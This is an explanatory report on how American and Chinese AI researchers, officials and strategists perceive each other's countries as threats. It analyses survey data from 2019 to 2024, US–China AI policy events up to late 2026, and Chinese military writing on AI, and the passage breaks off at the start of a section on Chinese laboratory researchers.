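# How American and Chinese AI Researchers See Each Other's Countries as Threats, and How That Fear Shapes AI Policy

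## What threat perception means here, and the events behind it

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and people in each country worry about what the other will do with them. Since 2022 American officials have restricted sales of advanced chips to China, arguing mainly that the Chinese military would use them. Some Chinese officials see reliance on American technology as a weakness, and in 2026 they began to worry about American AI that can break into computer networks. Researchers, company executives and policy experts in both countries debate these threats, and some of them advise government while others have products to sell. They differ in what they fear and how strongly they fear it.

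### Capability and intention

Threat perception is a judgement that another actor can do harm and either intends to or might come to. Outsiders can estimate capability fairly well by testing published models, counting chips or looking at the electricity supply. They have to infer intention from speeches, plans and past conduct, and a government can change its mind.

Suppose two American analysts agree that the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one and can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. One thinks the Chinese government wants such models mainly to raise factory output and cope with an ageing population. The other thinks the Chinese military would use them to attack American utilities in a crisis over Taiwan. They disagree about how dangerous Chinese AI is even though they agree about how good it is. More benchmark results would not settle this, because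 the disagreement is about how China would use the models.

Real readers of Chinese policy disagree in much the same way. Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, who led a US national security commission, wrote in their 2021 *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that they took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a more mundane outlook in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He says the Communist Party asks what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

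The two judgements can also influence each other. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in the journal *International Security*, describes a view that states should look at an adversary's military capabilities when they assess its intentions, because a big change in armament, such as a unilateral cut, is credible information about whether it means to fight. That inference is less reliable for AI than for tanks, since the same chips can serve a hospital or a missile unit. Rousseau, in *Identifying Threats and Threatening Identities*, describes an older dispute between scholars who think fear depends mainly on material power and those who think it depends mainly on shared values and identity. If the second group is right, an American might fear a Chinese model but not an identical British one.

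### Four objects of fear

"Fear of China" and "fear of America" each cover at least four different worries, which call for different remedies.

One perceived threat is the other state's military use of AI, including for cyberattacks. Schmidt and Work feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort in future conflicts". The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave similar reasons when the department restricted chip sales in October 2022. It said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that Chinese forces used such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous systems.

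Another worry concerns values. Schmidt and Work called the contest "a values competition" and described China's domestic surveillance as a chilling precedent. The Trump administration's 2025 strategy, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, directs a federal testing centre to examine Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The feared harm happens in peacetime, on ordinary users' screens, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not address it.

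Another fear is losing one's competitive position. The leader fears being overtaken, while the follower fears being shut out. China's State Council acknowledged in its 2017 plan, available in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), that the country lagged in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. Some of what people in this debate call a threat is ordinary commerce, which can do harm without hostile intent. For example, a Chinese company that sells a good model at a twentieth of the American price hurts its competitors.

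The last fear is of an accident caused by racing. Developers who believe a rival is close behind may cut short their testing and release a system that they cannot control or that criminals can easily misuse. This falls outside the definition above because nobody intends the harm, and a person who holds this fear may be as nervous about laboratories at home as about those abroad. It belongs here because the rival's speed is the reason for the haste. Unlike the fear of being overtaken, which makes people want to go faster, this fear makes them want both countries to slow down.

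A single event can raise fears of attack and exclusion at once. In 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, gave only a limited group access to its Mythos model. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, reports a worry in Beijing that American firms could deny China such tools while Chinese telecom and logistics networks stayed exposed to attacks using them.

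### Asymmetry of size and asymmetry of object

Threat perception is asymmetric when two sides differ in how much they fear each other or in what they fear. An asymmetry of size exists when one side fears the same thing more than the other does. This would be the case if, hypothetically, 60 per cent of American researchers but only 30 per cent of Chinese researchers expected the other country's military to misuse AI. An asymmetry of object exists when the two sides fear different things, whether or not their fears are equally strong.

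Different fears can look the same in a survey. An American who fears Chinese cyberattacks and a Chinese engineer who fears losing access to chips might both tick "very concerned" on a questionnaire. A questionnaire about military misuse alone would miss the engineer's worry and make the Chinese side look calm. To interpret a finding that one side "fears more," we therefore need to know what the question was about. It also matters who was surveyed and on what topic, since surveys of researchers' trust in institutions and polls of the general public can give opposite impressions of which side is more afraid.

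### AGI, decisive advantage and the race narrative

Much of the American fear of being overtaken concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that no switch will flip when developers reach AGI, and that one could argue a form of it is already here. The term "super intelligence" has since become ambiguous too. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House announcement in September 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", so an American official who now says "super intelligence" may simply mean AI.

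A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. According to Transformer, three beliefs became popular together in Washington policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, they imply that a lead of even a few months is worth almost any sacrifice, because the runner-up could never catch up. If any one of them is wrong, the conclusion is much weaker. For example, if progress is gradual, a rival six months behind will have roughly the same tools six months later.

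The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing for AI supremacy and that one of them will win. People who repeat it often mean different things by winning. For those who believe in a decisive advantage, it means reaching AGI first. David Sacks, while he was President Trump's AI adviser, defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which makes the race a contest for market share. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, doubts that most of China is pursuing AGI. He calls the country "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is eager to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices but less interested in a single breakthrough.

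Transformer's reporter supports that view by pointing out that AI+, China's main programme for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI. This is decent evidence of declared priorities, but it doesn't rule out undeclared ones, and the founders of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are aiming for AGI.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger than the available evidence supports. It need not involve lying, and it is hard to prove because much of the evidence about intention is thin or secret. Transformer recounts a suspected case, reported by the *New Yorker*, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that the claim was a sales pitch.

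A security dilemma, by contrast, can arise even when no one exaggerates the threat. One state takes steps for its own safety, and these make another state feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, Washington withholds chips to keep them from the Chinese military, Beijing concludes that it must build its own, and Americans then see that effort as preparation for conflict.

### Whose fear

Sentences that begin "China fears" or "America fears" usually rest on what one group of people said. At least five groups matter here.

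Technical researchers build and study AI systems, so they know the most about what those systems can do, but they have no special access to a foreign government's intentions. Company leaders also know the technology, and they have revenue at stake. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang then headed Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. Executives with revenue at stake still disagree about export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models abroad. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, called them "misguided", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for tighter ones.

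Policy experts at universities and think tanks, such as Sheehan and Chan, spend more time than either group on Chinese documents and institutions. Officials make policy, and they disagree among themselves. Lee describes a split in Beijing between security hawks, who distrust American chips, and "development boosters", who want the computing power now. The public may have different concerns. In Edelman's account, Americans' unease about AI focuses on whether somebody will build a data centre in their town.

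People also move between the groups. Schmidt ran Google before he chaired the commission, and Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI to a senior technology post in the White House. The position that matters for reading a statement is the one its author held at the time.

### Events from 2017 to 2026

The arguments refer back constantly to a handful of events.

- July 2017: China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called AI "a new focus of international competition". It set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, by which last date China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center".
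- 2021: The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body under Schmidt and Work, published its final report. The two chairs warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and asked for $40 billion in federal research money as a "modest down payment".
- 7 October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and to the equipment for making them. It also barred Americans from supporting certain Chinese chip plants without a licence, and the controls have been at the centre of the policy debate ever since.
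- 20 January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), on the day Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Sacks cited R1 as proof that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.
- 23 July 2025: The Trump administration published its national strategy, and *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the statement that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. China released its own Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later, as the Atlantic Council noted in *Reading between the lines*.
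- Spring 2026: Anthropic's limited release of Mythos turned official talk about AI risk towards cyberattack. In Beijing, early suspicion of American hype gave way to concern.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing, the first trip there by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Tsinghua CISS records in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.
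- September 2026: At a three-day summit in Washington the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs.
- 19 November 2026: At a meeting in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

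Bessent's account of the agreement, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is only the American government's version. He said the agreement on military use had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. This gave Chinese developers another reason to fear being shut out. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

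## What surveys of AI researchers measure

The closest thing to a direct comparison of how American and Chinese AI researchers see the two countries is a survey from autumn 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine learning researchers how much they trusted various governments, militaries and companies, including American and Chinese ones, to handle advanced AI. The survey was not mainly about rivalry between the two countries, and most of the relevant numbers are in the supplementary tables. Those numbers are seven years old and come from small groups, but they are still worth examining closely because researchers trained in the two countries answered identical questions about both.

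### The 2019 survey

Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They offered respondents a one-in-ten chance of winning a $250 gift card. Of those emailed, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the questionnaire.

For the trust question, respondents imagined that an organisation had great influence over how people build and use advanced AI, then said how much they trusted it to act "in the best interests of the public". Scores ran from 0 ("no trust at all") through 1 ("not too much trust") and 2 ("a fair amount of trust") to 3 ("a great deal of trust"). Each person rated five organisations, drawn at random from a list of about twenty. Only people who did their research in the United States or China could be asked about the American and Chinese militaries by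 name.

Random drawing keeps a questionnaire short (the median respondent took 17 minutes), but it leaves fewer answers for each item. Only 115 people rated the Chinese government, and only 14 of those had an undergraduate degree from a Chinese university. Zhang and colleagues looked up online the country where each respondent earned that degree, and "US-educated" and "China-educated" refer to it. The labels ignore citizenship and later career, so someone with an undergraduate degree from Tsinghua who moved to California for a doctorate and a career counts as China-educated.

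### Trust in the two governments

The table gives each organisation's mean score, followed in brackets by the standard error and the number of people who answered. The standard error is a rough measure of how far the mean might be off because of who happened to be in the sample.

| Organisation | US-educated | China-educated |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 1.08 (0.14; 23) | 1.00 (0.19; 19) |
| Chinese government | 0.14 (0.06; 27) | 1.30 (0.16; 14) |
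| US military | 0.92 (0.20; 17) | 0.56 (0.19; 15) |
| Chinese military | 0.27 (0.14; 24) | 1.01 (0.22; 16) |
| Google | 1.41 (0.12; 32) | 1.71 (0.21; 17) |
| Microsoft | 1.38 (0.13; 30) | 1.90 (0.17; 16) |
| OpenAI | 1.44 (0.14; 24) | 1.81 (0.17; 21) |
| Tencent | 0.54 (0.09; 23) | 1.59 (0.17; 17) |
| Alibaba | 0.41 (0.08; 32) | 1.31 (0.20; 18) |
| Baidu | 0.44 (0.09; 32) | 1.00 (0.19; 19) |

On average, each group rated the government of the country where it had studied higher than the other government. US-educated respondents gave the US government 1.08 and the Chinese government 0.14, while China-educated respondents gave the Chinese government 1.30 and the US government 1.00. The gap was about three times as large among US-educated respondents (0.94, compared with 0.30).

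Groups this small can produce such a difference by luck. If two averages are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

- US-educated gap: √(0.14² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.15
- China-educated gap: √(0.19² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.25
- Difference between the gaps: 0.94 − 0.30 = 0.64, with a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.29

The gaps therefore differ by about 2.2 standard errors. By the usual rule of thumb, a result above two is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so this is decent evidence that the gaps differ in size. How much they differ is very uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.07 to 1.21, or from a trivial difference to about twice the one the survey found. The China-educated gap of 0.30 is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so we can't be confident that this group preferred the Chinese government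 at all.

Treating the averages as independent is a simplification, because some people rated both the American and Chinese governments. Each person rated only five organisations, so probably around a fifth of those who rated one government also rated the other. That overlap is small enough that the calculation should be roughly right, but it also means the "gap" mostly compares the answers of different people.

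Comparing the gaps between scores within each group is better than comparing the US-educated score for Beijing (0.14) with the China-educated score for Washington (1.00), because China-educated respondents gave higher scores in general. After adjusting for which organisations people rated, Zhang and colleagues found that US-educated respondents gave scores about 0.36 points lower than China-educated ones. Some of that difference may come from a habit of using the scale more generously. Subtracting one score from another within each group cancels out any habit that raises all of a group's scores equally.

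Respondents with European first degrees gave the US government 0.87 and the Chinese government 0.25. Zhang and colleagues also published averages for everyone educated in Asia, and removing the China-educated respondents leaves about 0.98 for the US government and 0.19 for the Chinese one. So all the groups put the US government at around 1, or "not too much trust", but everyone except the China-educated put the Chinese government close to zero.

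Researchers from Europe and the rest of Asia, whose countries were not competing for first place in AI, scored nearly as low, which makes it harder to attribute the US-educated score of 0.14 to American rivalry with China. The groups may have shared a judgement about one-party government or surveillance, or they may have read the same English-language news. The US-educated gap is still 0.32 larger than the European one, but that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

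### Militaries and companies

The same calculation for the two militaries is inconclusive. US-educated respondents rated the US military 0.92 and the Chinese military 0.27, a gap of 0.65. China-educated respondents rated the Chinese military 1.01 and the US military 0.56, a gap of 0.45. The gaps differ by 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.38, so the true difference could easily be zero or in the opposite direction.

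Military use is one of the main things American officials say they fear, but this survey doesn't show that American researchers distrust China's armed forces more than Chinese researchers distrust America's. Because we made two comparisons and found an asymmetry in only one, the result for governments deserves a little less confidence than 2.2 standard errors would justify on its own.

The asymmetry is much clearer for companies, although both groups favoured the American ones. US-educated respondents gave Google, Microsoft and OpenAI an average of 1.41 and Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba 0.46, a difference of 0.95. China-educated respondents gave the American companies an average of 1.81 and the Chinese companies 1.30, so they favoured the foreign side by 0.51.

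Comparing only Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with Chinese companies overstates trust in Western companies, because those three were among the best-regarded Western companies on the list. China-educated respondents gave Facebook 1.10 and Amazon 1.06, below both Tencent and Alibaba, and Google's lead over Tencent is too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues also ran a regression with all seven Western companies, including Facebook, Apple, Amazon and DeepMind. In that regression, US-educated respondents trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones by 0.71 points, and China-educated respondents by 0.27.

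The 0.27 is about two standard errors from zero, so the preference for Western companies among the China-educated is probably real but may be slight. The other group favoured companies from the country where it had studied by 0.71, while the China-educated marked such companies down by 0.27. These results differ by more than six standard errors, so the asymmetry is hard to doubt.

It is less clear how these trust ratings relate to fear. A researcher might trust Microsoft because she had read its papers or hoped to work there, without having any view about the US government. Still, Chinese-trained researchers in 2019 gave Microsoft 1.90 and the US military 0.56, which fits poorly with the idea that they saw American AI companies as arms of a hostile state.

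### Concern about the competition itself

The China-educated respondents expressed more concern than the US-educated ones on one question. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage various problems carefully over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"). Each person rated five problems from a list of 13 that included "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI".

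The 17 China-educated respondents who received that item gave it 2.26 on average, and the 39 US-educated respondents gave it 1.90. The difference of 0.36 is about 1.7 standard errors, and Zhang and colleagues report that it is not statistically significant. This result does not show that Chinese researchers worried more, and the survey is not proof that American researchers did either, since their average was lower on the only question that named the rivalry.

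US-educated respondents ranked it last of the 13 issues, and China-educated respondents ranked it tenth, above surveillance, unemployment and cyberattacks. Across the whole sample it scored 1.77 and came last by a wide margin, whereas the American public had given it 2.52 in a 2018 poll. Respondents from third countries gave it the lowest scores. Those with European degrees gave it 1.59, and the figures for Asia excluding China work out to about 1.6.

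Zhang and colleagues suspect that their wording lowered the score. A researcher could believe the risks of competition were serious and still doubt that companies and governments would manage them carefully. The wording also doesn't name the risk, so the scores could hide differences between what American and Chinese researchers fear.

### Why these numbers are weak evidence about fear

The most visible problem is that the groups are small. Each average for governments and militaries comes from 14 to 27 people. If two of the 14 China-educated respondents who rated the Chinese government had answered 3 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by 0.29 and its gap would have nearly doubled.

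A more serious problem is that most of the China-educated respondents worked in the United States. So few people in the sample did their research in China that Zhang and colleagues left them out of their main chart of trust in the militaries. Of the 60 people who rated the US military, 56 worked in the United States, as did 60 of the 66 who rated the Chinese military. So at least 11 of the 15 China-educated respondents who rated the US military, and at least 10 of the 16 who rated the Chinese military, were working in the United States.

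People who move to a country probably think better of it than those who stay at home. If so, researchers in Beijing or Shenzhen would have rated the US government below 1.00, and perhaps their own above 1.30. Suppose researchers in China had rated the US government 0.70 and their own 1.60. Their gap would have been 0.90, almost the same as the American one, and the asymmetry would have vanished. These figures are invented but not far-fetched, and the survey doesn't rule them out.

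The handling of "I don't know" answers may skew the results in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues replaced these answers with an overall average. If that was the whole sample's average for the organisation in question, a China-educated respondent who declined to judge the Chinese government was counted as 0.38, far below what other China-educated respondents gave. This would make the gap for China-educated respondents look smaller than it was. The tables by country of degree do not list how many people answered "I don't know", so the effect may be negligible.

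Even perfect figures of this kind would measure trust, and people can distrust an institution without fearing it. US-educated respondents trusted Facebook (0.55) about as little as Tencent (0.54), though presumably none of them saw Facebook as a foreign threat. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the American public's score of 1.56. Many of these researchers disliked the idea of the Pentagon shaping AI, but they may not have expected the Pentagon to harm them.

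Respondents also had to take the organisation's power for granted, so their scores reflect a judgement about its motives and perhaps its competence. Someone who thought the Chinese government ill-intentioned but years behind in AI would have given it a 0 without feeling threatened by it. The question doesn't specify which public's interests count, so a respondent might trust the Chinese government to serve people in China and still worry about what it would do to people elsewhere.

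Respondents answered in 2019, three years before the October 2022 chip controls and before ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 and Mythos. China-educated respondents gave the prevention of AI cyberattacks 2.17 out of 3, one of their lowest scores, but by 2026 cyberattacks were at the centre of Beijing's worries about American AI. The profession has changed too. Only 12 per cent of the 2019 respondents worked in Asia, while Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, said as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS in 2022 were Chinese.

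Bias in who replied to the invitation seems a smaller worry. Compared with a sample of people who didn't reply, respondents had less-cited work and were more likely to be in universities (80 per cent against 68), but similar shares had been educated in Asia (39 per cent against 43). The survey misses engineers who build products and don't publish, and it provides little information about the executives who are most outspoken about China.

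### American engineers on China as a threat

RAND, an American policy research institute, came closer to measuring threat perception in its 2022 report *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. Its researchers surveyed 1,178 software engineers and other technical staff between December 2020 and April 2021 (ExecutiveGov, 2022). The respondents were employees of traditional defence contractors and large Silicon Valley companies, and graduates of leading computer science departments.

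UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a page from Argentina's national defence university, reprints RAND's key findings. More than 75 per cent of each group surveyed, including engineers at defence contractors and in Silicon Valley, regarded China and Russia as serious threats to the United States. They agreed even though almost 20 per cent of the defence contractors' engineers had served in the US armed forces, against less than 2 per cent of those in Silicon Valley. Since few of these engineers had served, a military career wasn't the main reason they saw China as a threat.

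The same engineers had little trust in elected officials or the heads of federal agencies, and trusted the heads of technology companies almost as little. About a third of those at the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Yet nearly 90 per cent of all respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from foreign aggression. An American engineer can evidently distrust the country's leaders and still believe that another country threatens it, which is another reason to distinguish trust scores from threat perception.

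Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) found similarly mixed views in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a survey of 160 AI professionals at US companies for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Only a minority trusted the US government and military to develop AI in the public interest, but 38 per cent felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects and nearly 40 per cent were neutral.

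RAND's figure reflects engineers' views of China as a threat to the United States in general. An engineer thinking of Taiwan, trade or stolen data would have agreed that China was a threat without considering AI. ExecutiveGov also reports that more than two-thirds of each group considered cyberattacks a critical threat. This finding is closer to the subject, but it concerns a type of attack rather than a country.

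The response rate was also only 1.1 per cent, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, so RAND must have approached more than 100,000 people to get its 1,178 answers. The few who agree to discuss military AI may hold unusual views, and it is hard to guess in which direction. Aiken and colleagues had a response rate of 4 per cent and called their own results a first step for much the same reason.

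Most importantly, RAND surveyed only the American side. The 75 per cent figure may show that most American engineers saw China as a threat, but we would need Chinese engineers' answers to a matching question to know whether they feared the United States less.

### Chinese students on cooperation

The most useful recent survey from the Chinese side covers students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, collected 1,028 valid responses in April 2024, 510 from Tsinghua University and 518 from Peking University. They recruited through "Treehole" forums, which only current students of each university can enter, and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan. Many students at these universities will go on to influential positions, so their opinions matter more than those of most students. But the respondents aren't yet researchers, and Corvino and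 Li did not restrict the sample to people studying AI.

When students were asked whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 60.7 per cent disagreed, 25.7 per cent agreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

General fear of AI doesn't explain that result, because 80 per cent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm and only 17 per cent agreed that it could threaten humanity with extinction. Forty-three per cent opposed a six-month pause in developing large systems, while 35 per cent supported one. When they ranked the risks of AI, surveillance and loss of privacy came first overall, and increased political tension came fourth, behind misinformation and existential risk.

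But the students' reasons for wanting cooperation could be almost opposite. One might think a race would lead both countries to neglect testing. Another might think the United States would use AI against China unless an agreement stopped it. A third might have noticed that any rule would need both countries' agreement, since only they have leading models. All three would have ticked the same box, though only the second sees the United States as a threat.

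Some may also have ticked it because it was the safe answer. Participants gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and Corvino and Li warn that fear of the authorities can lead people in such surveys to say what seems acceptable. They single out two questions as politically sensitive, the one on cooperation and the one on whether the Chinese government should regulate AI (85.3 per cent said it should). On both, the majority chose the government's stated preference. The answers may still be sincere, since a majority of Americans also favour regulating AI, but the 60.7 per cent figure may differ from what students would say in private.

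Even if the Chinese students answered sincerely, their 60.7 per cent can't be compared with RAND's 75 per cent to show that Americans are more fearful, because the American engineers rated a country as a threat, while the students judged whether cooperation was necessary. A person can consistently believe both that a rival is dangerous and that an agreement with it is essential, as many supporters of nuclear arms control did.

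### The survey that nobody seems to have run

No survey from 2024 to 2026 appears to have asked AI researchers in both countries what they think of each other's governments, militaries or companies. DeepSeek alarmed Washington and Mythos alarmed Beijing during this gap, so there is no good way to tell from survey data whether the asymmetry of 2019 has grown, shrunk or reversed among researchers.

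O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, which they believe is the largest survey of its kind. They wanted to know whether public debate and company priorities reflected researchers' own opinions. A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, heard from 475 researchers and devoted one of the 17 chapters of its report to geopolitics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

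Other groups have been surveyed more than AI researchers. *Threat and Opportunity* describes the Carter Center's polling of the Chinese public about the United States, and *Surveying the Experts* reports what 79 former US officials and China experts told the think tank CSIS in December 2025. Neither group's answers can substitute for those of researchers. In the 2019 data, American researchers and the American public differed widely on the US military and on competition with China, and researchers in China may differ from the Chinese public just as much.

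A survey that filled the gap would need several hundred respondents working in China, and protections they trusted. It would also have to ask about particular harms, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the loss of access to chips, and ask separately whether the other country could cause them and whether it would want to. Recruiting would probably be the hardest part, since a researcher in Beijing has little to gain from telling foreign academics what she thinks of either government.

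Some scholars study public statements instead. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compiles what officials in both countries have said about AI, security and international cooperation. Such statements are current and plentiful in both countries, but very few officials build AI, and they choose their words for an audience.

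## What Chinese AI researchers and strategists fear from the United States

Chinese officials discuss American AI in public, but so do military academics writing in defence journals, engineers arguing on WeChat, and state newspapers, which criticise American companies by name. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of these writings, so they can show which fears exist among which people, but not how common each fear is. Most of them also appeared under censorship, which limits how much we can learn from any one of them.

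### Reading statements made under censorship

In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a sceptical essayist explains that savvy Chinese experts generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines. Prominent people may also repeat a message because they were told to, whether or not they agree with it. Experts can speak more freely on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled on a view.

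A public statement is therefore most informative when people who disagree with it would be unlikely to make it. To use invented numbers, suppose half of China's AI researchers distrust Anthropic. If 20 per cent of them criticise the company in public, and 10 per cent of the other half do the same because criticism is safe and popular, there is a two-in-three chance that a given critic distrusts it. If 5 per cent of the other half praise the company in public, but only 0.5 per cent of those who distrust it do, there is about a 91 per cent chance that someone who praises it means it. So one favourable remark about an American company can be better evidence of the speaker's view than one hostile remark.

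The date of a statement matters for the same reason. State newspapers were attacking Anthropic by June 2026, and on 30 August state television's social media account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) published a long attack on the company. What Chinese technologists wrote in April is probably a better guide to what they think than what they wrote in September, when they knew which opinion the state favored.

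Private conversations avoid censorship but are biased in another way, because the Chinese researchers foreigners meet tend to speak English, attend international conferences and want to keep working with people abroad. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zhang (2026) describes talking to a Chinese attendee at the ICML conference in Seoul. She told him that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to dominate AI because he sincerely prefers them to dictatorships. The man was baffled that Amodei had no other motive.

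The exchange is revealing, but he travels widely, works closely with researchers and isn't a technical expert. An engineer at a military contractor in Chengdu is much less likely to have that conversation with a foreign writer. If she did, she would have good reasons to stress cooperation and say little about war. The writer also chooses which remarks to publish, and surprising ones make better articles.

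### Military writers

The most systematic evidence about Chinese strategists comes from articles they wrote for one another. For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng searched China's largest academic database for every article with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in its title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. The writers were mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, most of them at Chinese military institutes, universities or companies.

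Zeng reviewed every article and used a text-analysis program, Weiciyun, to count words and find which ones most often appeared next to "USA". Ninety of the articles (64 per cent) mentioned the United States. The articles named it more often than all other countries combined, in phrases such as "US military", "American research" and "the US publishes".

These counts measure attention, which doesn't necessarily imply fear. Zeng judged the authors' views of the United States by reading their work, and concluded that they used the country both as a benchmark that showed how far China had fallen behind and as a model whose ideas, policies and even terminology they could copy. An engineer might cite an American drone programme in a single paragraph both as proof that China was late and as a design for what it should build.

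In the earliest article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang described American computer systems that help commanders make decisions, and urged China to "have some sense of urgency" about studying them. Chinese defence writers then showed little interest in the subject until 2015. Zeng links the surge that followed to the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon plan from late 2014 to keep the American military advantage through new technology, and to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo worked and what armies might do with such a program.

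Hu Xiaofeng of the People's Liberation Army's National Defence University made the most alarming argument in the collection. He wrote in 2016 that an army can catch up in mechanisation by buying new equipment, and can catch up gradually in information technology. But he thought an army that falls behind in AI may never catch up, "because war may not give you time". This resembles the belief in a decisive strategic advantage that became popular in Washington after ChatGPT, although Hu was writing six years earlier and about war rather than AGI.

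Hu feared military defeat. Wang Li, of the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, was also concerned about pressure short of war, and wrote in 2017 that "being backward means being under the control of others". Both men worried about falling behind because a stronger military could then defeat or coerce China. Engineers at a company that is losing market share may also talk about catching up, but the company's problem is commercial.

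Not everyone in the collection shared the urgency. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI with only a vague understanding of it could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the Chinese military. Zeng found few such warnings. But people who write about military AI tend to believe in it, and some work for organisations that would receive funding if China decided to catch up. They had reasons to exaggerate both the technology's importance and the American lead.

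Zeng's conclusion that anxiety in Beijing is "no less significant" than in Washington goes further than his evidence supports. He did not analyse a matching set of American articles or count how many Chinese authors treated the United States as a threat and how many treated it as an example. The United States also publishes more of its military plans than most countries, so Chinese authors would cite it often even if they weren't afraid of it.

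The title search would also miss an article on drone swarms whose title didn't use both words. The collection stops in 2022, the year of the first big chip restrictions, so it doesn't show how Chinese officers reacted to most of the events that now dominate the debate. Still, these authors wrote in Chinese for their colleagues, so their articles are a better source on military thinking than a diplomat's speech. The authors do not speak for the Chinese military, and Zeng had no access to its internal documents.

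### Laboratory researchers and American companies

In the statements that have reached English-speaking readers, researchers at Chinese AI companies, by contrast, talk most about American companies trying to shut them out.

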